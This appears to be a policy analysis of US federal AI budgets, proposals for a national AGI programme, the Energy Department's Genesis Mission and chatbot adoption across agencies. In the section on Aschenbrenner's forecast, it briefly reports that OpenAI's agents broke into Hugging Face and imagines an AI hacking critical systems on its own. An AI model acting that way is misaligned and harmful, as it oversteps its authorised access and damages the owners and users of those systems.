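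NSF pays for much of the country's academic research on AI. In 2025 Trump asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $4.9 billion, to $3.9 billion, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). The request would have cut NSF's core AI research by 25%, compared with 57% for its computing research as a whole. For 2027 he proposed cutting NSF by 55%, to $4 billion, while applied AI funding at the Energy Department and the Pentagon held steady or grew, according to *Applied AI and Quantum Funding Holds Firm in FY2027 Amid Science Cuts* (Griffin, 2026). Those figures imply that NSF's budget was nearly $9 billion before the proposed 2027 cut, so Congress seems to have largely rejected the 2025 request.

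NSF also runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which shares computing power among research teams. NITRD gives no separate figure for it. Whatever its budget, a programme that shares computing power so widely is poorly suited to pursuing AGI.

DARPA's AI budget has shrunk partly because some programmes have finished. One was Machine Common Sense, part of a kind of research that the Special Competitive Studies Project called a stepping stone toward AGI. NITRD's previous supplement listed it among several programmes whose completion lowered DARPA's AI request for 2025. The 2026 request was lower again, by a quarter, while DARPA's request for electronics research rose by more than a third, to $1 billion. Better chips would help with building both AGI and radars.

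The Energy Department's spending is harder to classify. Its laboratories have supercomputers that could train large models, and its Genesis Mission, a newer effort to apply AI to science, comes closer to a national AI programme than anything else in the civilian budget. The AI research that NITRD counts for the department covers energy technology, nuclear weapons and scientific computing.

In a September 2025 memo on the 2027 research budget, the White House (2025) told agencies that their priorities should make America the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies, including AI and quantum information science. The resulting request proposed more money for AI and quantum research and a cut of about $707 million to the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). It also proposed cutting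 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI.

The budget protects AI while cutting other agencies, but these look more like cuts the administration wanted anyway than sacrifices that would suggest an AGI aim. The administration had already tried to shrink the cybersecurity agency the year before, and it proposed deep cuts to NSF, which funds some of the most basic AI research.

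### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, including $350 billion in mandatory money. The $102.5 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy is part of that $350 billion, so it depends on Congress passing another reconciliation law. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls this a bet. Passage will become less likely in January 2027, when Democratic majorities take over.

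The Pentagon's 2026 research request of $112.9 billion already assumed $37.1 billion in supplemental funding. The Congressional Research Service calculated that defense research funding would have fallen by 18% without it.

Four items add up to the $102.5 billion:

- Drones and autonomous weapons would get $53.6 billion. The money would pay for production, operator training, logistics and defenses against enemy drones, according to Ars Technica's *Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations’ military budgets* (2026).
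- AI data centers and chips would get $46 billion over several years. The law firm summary Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes this item as a "sovereign AI arsenal".
- A programme called AI-Enabled Deterrence would get $2.4 billion. Its details are classified.
- The Pentagon's "Pace Setting Projects" would get $500 million to automate work such as intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

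The drone money would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which started in late 2025 with $225 million, according to Trimble in *Debrief*. Trimble puts the group's request at $54.6 billion, and the extra billion is probably regular appropriations. The increase is large, but it would pay for buying and using machines, which is adoption. DefenseScoop's *DOD plans largest-ever investment in drones, anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports a defense official's statement that all of the $70 billion requested for drones and counter-drone weapons was going into existing systems and technologies. Much of the software in a drone is also narrow, trained to recognise a vehicle or hold a course when an enemy jams its signal.

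The money for data centers is the strongest candidate for an AGI purpose in any public federal budget. The Pentagon complains that it has bought clusters of AI chips piecemeal, and it now wants infrastructure that the government owns. DefenseScoop reported plans for hardened data centers cleared for highly classified work, and a first fleet of advanced chips and AI supercomputers to put in them. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a $4.2 billion procurement line that had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Both figures are probably parts of the same $46 billion.

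According to the Department of War, the regional computing centers would support a "strategic training core". That could equally mean training a frontier model from scratch or adapting commercial models to secret data, which takes far less computing. The department justifies the project by citing its "accelerating mission demands" and names no level of capability it wants to reach. The Pentagon would still have plenty of uses for the computers if AI progress stopped. The project therefore fits adoption best, with some element of frontier leadership.

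### How much could pay for a frontier model

Public documents show no federal money whose stated purpose is training a general-purpose frontier model. A broader count would include money that could plausibly support one by paying for general methods or the necessary computers.

A generous upper limit for federal research spending related to frontier models is all the core AI funding at NSF, DARPA, the Energy Department and the rest of the Pentagon, about $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025, or 43% of NITRD's total. The true share must be much smaller, because agencies divide this money among many projects, including work on machine vision and language analysis that has little to do with frontier models.

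For the Pentagon's 2027 request, the ceiling is the $46 billion for data centers, or 45% of the $102.5 billion. Including the classified $2.4 billion raises it to 47%. The Pentagon could reach this ceiling only if Congress granted the whole request and officials changed the stated purpose.

### Manhattan, Apollo and the technology companies

People who want a national AGI programme often compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that annual spending on each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, in 1946 for the Manhattan Project and 1966 for Apollo. US GDP is now roughly $31 trillion, so the same share would be about $125 billion a year.

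Adjusting for inflation gives much smaller numbers. In 2008 dollars, the Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in total and Apollo cost $98 billion. Prices have risen by about half since then, so the totals are roughly $33 billion and $147 billion today. Both methods are legitimate, but share of GDP is the better measure of how much a government will give up to reach a goal, because the country was much poorer in 1946 than it is now.

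| Spending | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project or Apollo, peak year, scaled to today's economy | $125 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal AI research, fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | 0.01% |
| Pentagon request for AI data centers, if spent in one year | $46 billion | 0.15% |
| Four technology companies' capital spending, planned for 2026 | $725 billion | 2.3% |

Federal spending on AI research would have to grow about thirtyfold to match the peak of either program. The Pentagon's data center money would close a bit more than a third of that gap, but only if the Pentagon spent several years' worth at once.

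Private spending is far larger than any of these. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they spend as much as the federal government's annual AI research budget about every two days. This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the companies' total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and buildings abroad. But even a quarter of that total would exceed spending on Apollo in its peak year.

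The Congressional Research Service made its comparison to see whether the Manhattan Project and Apollo were good models for energy research, and its doubts apply to AI as well. Each programme had one clear goal, and the government was the customer. Energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, and its products had to succeed in the private market. Federal AI research today looks more like energy research. Its goals include better medicine, stronger defenses and American leadership, and private companies build most of the products.

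### The $32 billion target

In May 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group on AI called for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024) cited the group's roadmap in a paper on AI research. SCSP noted that companies like OpenAI and Google gave America a strong advantage, but warned that China was raising public research spending and subsidising computing power to close the gap.

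Congress has not come close to the target. Civilian agencies had about $3.3 billion for AI research in fiscal 2025, roughly a tenth of the target, and Trump's request for 2026 was about 7% of it. The senators had a broader range of activities in mind than NITRD counts, so the real gap is somewhat smaller, but no plausible recount would close it. The Pentagon's requests don't count toward the target, which excluded defense.

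The $32 billion target reflects Congress's commitment to research leadership more than any interest in AGI. Its supporters were mainly worried about losing a lead to China. Lawmakers whose main goal was AGI might also have supported spending that much, but Congress did not provide the money.

### Does a small research budget mean no AGI aim?

A government might spend little on general AI research because it has no interest in AGI, or because it wants AGI but expects private companies to pay for it. Some evidence suggests that US officials expect companies to pay. NITRD describes federal AI research as work that "intentionally complements industry investments", and in 2024 Jake Sullivan welcomed the fact that taxpayers did not have to cover the full cost of training AI.

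How the government spends money alongside private investment should show whether it wants AGI but is leaving companies to build it. If so, it would protect long-term research that companies neglect, and it might offer loans or purchase guarantees that depended on AI reaching some level of general ability. It would also need a plan for stepping in if investors lost interest. A government without that aim would spend mostly on uses of AI and cut long-term research as readily as other spending. If private investment collapsed, it would worry more about jobs and share prices than about a delay to AGI.

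Spending so far looks more like a push for broad adoption than for AGI. The administration asked Congress to cut NSF's AI research by 42% and DARPA's by a quarter, then requested $53.6 billion for drones. NITRD attributes part of the drop to accounting, because agencies often end up funding more AI research than they requested. That may be true, but it doesn't explain a proposal to halve NSF's budget. No public budget line ties money to AGI.

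The Pentagon's data centers are the main evidence that federal AI budgets aim at AGI. If Congress funds them and officials reserve most of the capacity for training one general model, the judgement that the budgets don't aim at AGI would have to change. A sharp fall in private investment would be a stronger test, but it hasn't happened. While companies keep increasing their spending, a government that relies on them to build AGI has little reason to show that in its own budget.

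### What secret budgets could hide

Public budgets are not a fully reliable guide to what the government is building. Those published during the Manhattan Project did not reveal that the United States was developing an atomic bomb. In February 1944, congressional leaders who knew almost nothing about the project gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check." The project's cost grew from an early estimate of about $148 million to $2.2 billion.

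A secret AGI programme costing 0.4% of GDP would be much harder to hide today than in the past. That is more than the Pentagon's entire research request for 2026. The programme would also need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make, and so much electricity that the local utility would notice.

A smaller programme could exist without showing up in the published totals. The classified $2.4 billion for AI-Enabled Deterrence is more than seven times what DARPA spends on AI research in a year. It may well pay for cyber weapons or targeting software, but a few billion dollars might also cover a large training run on commercial computers.

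## Proposals for a government AGI programme, and the Genesis Mission

No public budget line pays for building AGI, but several people with influence in Washington have proposed a government programme to build it. The closest existing programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025.

### What the proposals asked for

The most official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

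The commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These standards differ, since a system could match a typical professional at everything and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians.

The recommendation was more specific about means. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-center companies. The defense secretary would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority for defense orders. If Nvidia had a DX-rated order and a cloud company's order for the same scarce chips, it would have to fill the rated order first. This comes close to passing the sacrifice test, because other buyers would wait so that an AGI project could go ahead.

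The Defense Production Act, the law behind these ratings, might allow much more. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a president might be able to use it to make companies accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took most of the advanced chips, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the laboratories would remain private companies.

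Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Asked about losing control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way but that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. He did not address whether the government that had it could control it.

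The January 2025 memo by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was more detailed. Besides the AGI cluster on a military base, it called for several "moonshot" programmes at once, on the theory that AGI depends less on hardware than the space race did and that the country could afford more than one attempt. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would report to the president for six months, like the 1940 committee that drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb. A national infrastructure bank would attract private capital with cheap loans, guarantees and equity investments. A section headed "The Nationalization Issue" left officials to clarify the government's role in relation to the companies.

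In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories, the cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

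Aschenbrenner thought that only the state could keep Chinese spies away from a superintelligence, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful military weapon. He compared the likely turning point to March 2020, when Washington went from ignoring Covid to spending trillions within weeks. He thought one possible trigger was an AI system that hacked critical systems by itself.

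OpenAI's agents did something like that in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Trump responded with the Super Intelligence Force and a voluntary accord, and the laboratories remain separate competitors. This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast, though the break-in was less serious than an attack on a power grid, and his deadline is still one or two years away.

### The objections

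The best-known objection is that a national AGI project would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that China would have reason to fear such a project because its survival would be at risk if America lost control of a superintelligence, and it would face an opponent with overwhelming power if America kept control. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects early, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They describe extreme escalation as the typical outcome of a "Superintelligence Manhattan Project". Schmidt, a former head of Google, also founded SCSP, which had recommended Manhattan-style programmes two months earlier.

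SCSP's memo supports part of their reasoning. In it, SCSP asked for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that another country turned against the United States, which assumes that sabotage is possible. But sabotage deters only under certain conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that AGI projects would need security good enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and interfere. Training also has to remain visible, as it is when it requires many thousands of advanced chips.

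Aschenbrenner's project would be designed to remove those conditions. Effective security would weaken the threat of sabotage, but if it failed, China could steal the model as well as attack it. The most dangerous time would probably be while the government was still building the secure site, because a rival might see that as its last chance to act. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites an article in which Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that mutual sabotage probably won't work at all. Even so, a publicly declared race would give China a clearer reason to interfere than competition among private companies does.

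The Obsolete Newsletter also accused the commission of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence" about China. The two Chinese institutes in SCSP's memo show that Beijing supports AGI research, but not that it is making an all-out effort that would justify a Manhattan Project in response.

The project might also be unnecessary. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* notes that every tank depends on electricity, but private firms developed electricity, and the government has remained a customer, often not even the largest one. Aschenbrenner, however, argues that superintelligence will be more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. Which view is right depends on how sudden and decisive the military advantage turns out to be, and no AI system built so far has settled that.

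### What Washington did with them

Congress neither created nor funded the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still circulating their report, while lawmakers were busy with the tax and spending bill. That July's AI Action Plan did not include AGI. David Sacks feared a merger of corporate and state power, which reasonably describes what Aschenbrenner expected.

Trump made the same comparison in Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which he signed on 24 November 2025, a year after the commission's report. The order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it never mentions AGI. It defines the mission as an effort to speed up the application of AI to scientific discovery.

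### How the platform works

The Energy Department runs 17 national laboratories, several of which descend from the Manhattan Project. The order tells it to connect their data, computers and instruments with companies' AI in a single platform. One of the projects it has funded, led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, aims to find better ways of extracting rare-earth elements from American sources. That involves designing molecules that bind to particular metals. On the finished platform, the work might go like this:

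1. **Data.** The team gathers what the laboratories already know about how molecules bind to metals. Much of this is in forms that AI models can't easily use. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, says that making data ready for AI takes far more than putting it on a website. By November 2026, teams had prepared hundreds of datasets.
2. **Computing.** Supercomputers simulate molecules that nobody has made, and the results become further training data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is contributing two new systems, Discovery and Lux, according to Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*.
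3. **Models.** The department's specialised models predict which molecules will bind best. Researchers can also use general-purpose frontier models through a Model Access Gateway, which FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes. They sign in through their own institution, choose a model and receive an access key without a separate purchase. One of these models could act as an agent that plans the search and runs the simulations.
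4. **Experiments.** Robotic laboratories make and test the most promising molecules. The results go back into the data, and the search starts again.

The last step is probably the least developed. The order asked the department only to review its robotic laboratories within the first 240 days. It gave the department 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one scientific problem. The department showed a version on 22 July in a pre-recorded video that slightly disappointed some of the audience.

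Some laboratories need such a system to keep up with their instruments. AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that an X-ray laser at the SLAC laboratory in California will produce up to 40 terabytes of data a second, more than people can process as it arrives.

### Targets and partners

The Department of Energy, rather than the order, set the mission's main target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That requires growth of about 7% a year. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil applies the target to the roughly $1 trillion that the country spends annually on research and development. Companies spend most of that money, so the department is trying to double the output of work it mostly doesn't control. Gil and the laboratory directors declined to name one achievement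 that would count as success.

In February 2026 Gil also said that AI could make research a hundred times faster (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The two figures are compatible, because AI might cut a month of data analysis to an afternoon while a fusion experiment still took years to build.

The department's industry partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. A wider consortium has grown from about 40 members in July 2026 to around 70. Research teams usually own what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it.

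### Money and first results

The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office for fiscal 2027. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis-related work, less than two-fifths of the request. The department is operating at its 2026 funding level under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) says the new Congress will very likely decide the final figure.

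The Department of Energy has meanwhile used money it already had. It announced $320 million for AI science projects in December 2025, mostly at national laboratories, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025). It then set aside $293 million for a competition among research teams and had allocated $250 million by July. In October it announced another 12 awards worth $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the two rounds don't overlap, the competition has exceeded its original budget.

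About 15 agencies say they have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission. That is more than all the federal AI research funding counted for fiscal 2025, so the figure probably covers several years or includes research that agencies were already doing.

Most of the first-year results that officials cite are signs of activity. The department received more than 5,000 proposals and chose 297 projects, with teams in all 50 states. It also signed a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan. These numbers show that scientists want the tools and the money, but not that research has become more productive. Most of the teams won their awards in July, so it would be unfair to expect that of them.

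Gil has asked Congress for more research money and for a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### How far it resembles an AGI programme

| Feature | AGI programme, as proposed | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | AGI, before China | Double the productivity of American research |
| General-purpose models | The main thing the programme exists to produce | Tools that companies supply |
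| Money | Government contracts pay the companies | Companies contribute $2.5 billion in kind |
| Priority for supplies | DX rating for AI equipment | None in the order |
| Access | Aschenbrenner expected a secure site for a few hundred researchers | Teams from 342 institutions in the July awards, and a partnership with Japan |

The biggest difference is that the commission wanted the government to pay companies to reach AGI, whereas Genesis gives scientists the models that companies have already built. Genesis is also much smaller. Even the rejected $1.2 billion request was about 1% of what the Manhattan Project's peak year would cost today at the same share of the economy.

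The order also allows a more ambitious reading. Trump wanted "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", and the platform is to have computers capable of training large models. Gil has described AI systems that could carry out the whole scientific method, from forming a hypothesis to analysing the results. A system that could do this in every field would come close to AGI on many definitions, and a future administration could use the same computers to pursue AGI.

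But the projects have much narrower aims, such as fusion reactors, RNA structures and microchips for extreme conditions. The October announcement said they would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence", but by then "Super Intelligence" only meant AI. If AI stopped improving, researchers would still want the cleaned-up data, shared computers and existing models. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil described the aim as "AI for something — for science, for engineering." Genesis is mostly an adoption programme for scientists, with some frontier leadership in its specialised models and computers.

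The Genesis Mission may have taken money from other science, although Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed claims that his office was diverting research funds to it. Even if the claims are true, they are weak evidence that the mission aims at AGI, because a department might also move the funds if it simply thought AI would help physicists more than its other grants did.

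## AI use in federal agencies and the armed forces

The Genesis Mission gives scientists access to models that companies have already built. Both administrations have also urged the rest of the civil service and the armed forces to use such models. This push is easier to measure than most federal AI policy, because officials can count contracts, users and AI systems. It also makes the government a large customer of the AI companies, and that revenue could help pay for more capable models.

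### The budget office's rules

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues memoranda telling agencies how to use and buy AI. It published two in April 2025, replacing Biden's versions, and a third that December. None of them applies to AI in national security systems, so they exclude much of the AI use at the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

The first, M-25-21, is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which covers the use of AI. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who promotes AI and is accountable for its risks. Large agencies had to publish an AI strategy within 180 days. Most agencies must also list their uses of AI in a public inventory every year, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

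The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A benefits agency's fraud filter, for example, would probably qualify, even if an official checks each claim it flags. The agency would have to test it before use and assess its effects on privacy and civil rights. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt.

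M-25-21 also tells agencies to favour, where possible, models that are easier to explain and need less data and computing power. This is sensible for a benefits office, but a government that wanted its purchases to advance frontier AI would ask for roughly the opposite.

The second memorandum, OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), tells agencies to look for state-of-the-art products, buy American ones where the law allows, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Contracts must permanently bar companies from training their commercial models on non-public agency data unless the agency explicitly agrees. Federal records could be valuable training material, so this rule limits one way government customers might help companies improve their models.

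The third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), implements Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must hand over basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and test results. If a supplier breaks the rules and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can end the contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) objected that it lets suppliers evaluate themselves and applies weak scrutiny to existing contracts. Her second point is fair, since agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable" until they renew them.

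Analysts disagree about how much federal AI policy changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, from the think tank Brookings, stresses what the 2025 rules kept. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes a change of purpose from "governance-led adoption" to "adoption-led governance". The two views are compatible, because Trump kept the chief AI officers and the inventories but gave the officers more reason to speed up adoption.

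### What the counts measure

Denford and colleagues also report how many federal contracts for AI existed in three separate years.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts | 472 | 961 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with AI contracts, out of 441 | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Money committed | – | $355 million | $7.2 billion |
| Most that the contracts could pay | – | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

The dollar figures are more informative than the number of contracts, which counts a small software purchase the same as a large weapons project. The money committed and the possible total both rose about twentyfold in two years, although the article gives the increase in committed money as 966%, which doesn't match its own figures. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of the possible total, or 98%. But agencies had committed only about 8% of what the contracts could pay, and they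 may never spend the rest.

The other main measurement is Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026). It combines the agencies' inventories for 2023 to 2025 with federal job advertisements and interviews with technologists from eight agencies. Because the inventories leave out the Defense Department, the study covers the civilian agencies that account for very little of the contract totals.

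Agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The 13 largest agencies to report, each with more than 15,000 employees, reported 76% of the 2025 uses, up from 69% a year earlier. Five agencies accounted for over half of the list in each of the three years. On average, a large agency reported 211 uses and a small one five. Many of the uses are clerical, but 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs support medical care and 170 at the Justice Department support law enforcement.

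These numbers probably overstate the growth. Some of the increase came from clearer reporting instructions, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) found that the Energy Department had listed the same AI-assisted word processor three times. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still pilots or had not yet been deployed.

A longer list of AI systems can also be a sign of duplication. CFR's *AI in the Federal Government* examined the Justice Department, which reported 240 AI systems at the end of 2024 but had only 100 to 110 distinct uses for them. Its bureaus had 12 separate systems for reading licence plates. An FBI analyst might need up to seven AI systems for one case, and often had to reformat data by hand to move it between them.

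### Where adoption stalls

In a White House (2025) press release on the April 2025 memoranda, Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, blamed slow adoption largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. The evidence partly supports him. Agencies start planning a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so their plans for fiscal 2027 date from the spring of 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. Security reviews are also designed for software that rarely changes, and a major update usually triggers a new assessment. Getting approval to survey the public about a new tool can take an agency six to nine months.

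A shortage of skills is at least as serious. Brookings found more than 56,000 advertisements for technical jobs since 2016, of which just over 1,600 mentioned AI. The yearly number mentioning AI reached 318 in 2024, but agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. These counts miss some jobs that involve AI because their advertisements don't mention it. The administration also cut the workforce in early 2025, when many recently hired specialists were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Its replacement plan, the US Tech Force, would bring in about a thousand experts for limited terms.

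Felt and Pan (2026) note in *Governance of AI*, an Atlantic Council brief, that privacy policies can stop agencies from sharing the data that a joint AI system would need. Much government information is also not in digital form.

Trust is another problem, both inside the government and outside it. Some staff may hesitate to adopt AI because the administration openly linked it to job cuts. About half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% four years earlier. Agencies have done little to reassure them. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk management. Agencies had until April 2026 to document those safeguards, so some of the gaps may have closed since.

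None of these obstacles is a shortage of capable models, which fits the AI Action Plan's claim that the bottleneck is adoption. A better model could help with some of the obstacles, for example by cleaning up old records, but it could make security reviews and public distrust harder to deal with.

### Chatbots for three million people

Civilian agencies can get chatbots through the General Services Administration, whose OneGov programme negotiates a single price for the whole government. A related service called USAi offers models from several companies in one place. Felt and Pan list Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers.

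In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each directly with the same four companies, to apply their models to military work. It has since clashed with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. According to press reports cited by Brookings, the military used Claude, through the contractor Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's former president Nicolás Maduro.

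Most of the Pentagon's AI users do more mundane work. The Pentagon's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes its growth over the first six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has encouraged staff to use it, and officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with it, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

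GenAI.mil had grown to almost 1.7 million users by the start of July, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the service around the beginning of September, and 3 million people have access, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. Later that month, more than 2 million people used the service in one week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That is about two-thirds of those with access.

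These figures don't all measure the same thing. Constantin calls the 1.5 million "daily" users, while Hale says only that these workers use the service. Even a consistent count of users would not show whether the reports improved.

In January 2026 the Pentagon also launched an AI Acceleration Strategy, which Felt and Pan describe as a shift toward using advanced and agentic AI in military operations. Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The strategy focuses on putting such systems to use, and the automation projects in the Pentagon's 2027 budget request have a similar focus.

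In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. Like Clayton's case for being first, this is an argument for frontier leadership.

### Do these purchases pay for better models?

Very little of this money could pay for building more capable models. The OneGov deals cost agencies almost nothing, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*, so the companies are probably subsidising the government in the hope of winning customers. The Pentagon's four contracts total at most $800 million, which is tiny compared with the technology companies' own capital spending.

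Federal use of AI may indirectly encourage the development of stronger AI. Companies can show investors that millions of federal workers use their products, and some of those workers will ask for better ones. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, a paper from the research group Forethought, expects greater government use of AI to increase investment in developing it. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and purchases by any large customer would have it, whatever the customer's aims. The Pentagon's planned data centers, which may be used to train models, are a much more direct route from federal money to stronger AI.

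### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the day he signed the order renaming AI, Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about government services. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a claim on the site that it turns "29,000 websites into one". The chatbot runs on Gemini and Grok, and directs users to the right place for tasks such as replacing a Social Security card or booking a campsite.

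The executive order behind America.gov requires agencies to connect public services that have more than 100,000 users a year, according to Business Today's *Trump's America.gov goes live*. Tax filing and services sensitive to national security are exempt. The Office of Management and Budget has until 28 December to tell agencies how to comply.

Users can't yet complete transactions on America.gov. MeriTalk's *Trump Launches AI-Powered America.gov Platform* forecast that passport renewals and Medicare enrolment would be available before the end of 2026, while FedScoop reported plans for 2027. The later date seems more likely, given how long agencies usually take to connect their systems.

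At launch the chatbot also contradicted the president. It answered that earlier presidents had also declined their salaries, and that official sources did not show that fraud had changed the result of the 2020 election. Under M-26-04 a federal chatbot is supposed to be truthful, so these answers complied with the memo.

America.gov is the clearest case in which the government has publicly announced adoption as a goal. The White House says the site should reduce the estimated 10 billion hours Americans spend on federal paperwork each year. Meeting that goal depends on agencies connecting their systems and on people trusting the answers. It does not require a better model than those available in 2026, although the White House says the site uses "super intelligence".

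### Adoption as preparation for AGI

Vaintrob argues that governments should adopt today's AI to prepare for far more capable AI. She gives three reasons. First, advanced AI could create problems faster than officials can handle them without AI tools of their own. The office that enforces export controls, for example, might need software that monitors compliance automatically. Second, companies and agencies that use AI well could gain power at the expense of democratic institutions that don't. Third, a government that waits may have to automate during a crisis, with less time for testing.

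The argument is persuasive on one point, which is that a policy of adoption isn't evidence that the government dismisses AGI. An official who expected AGI within three years would have good reason to get AI into agencies now. But adoption, like any other preparation, doesn't show that the government wants AGI built.

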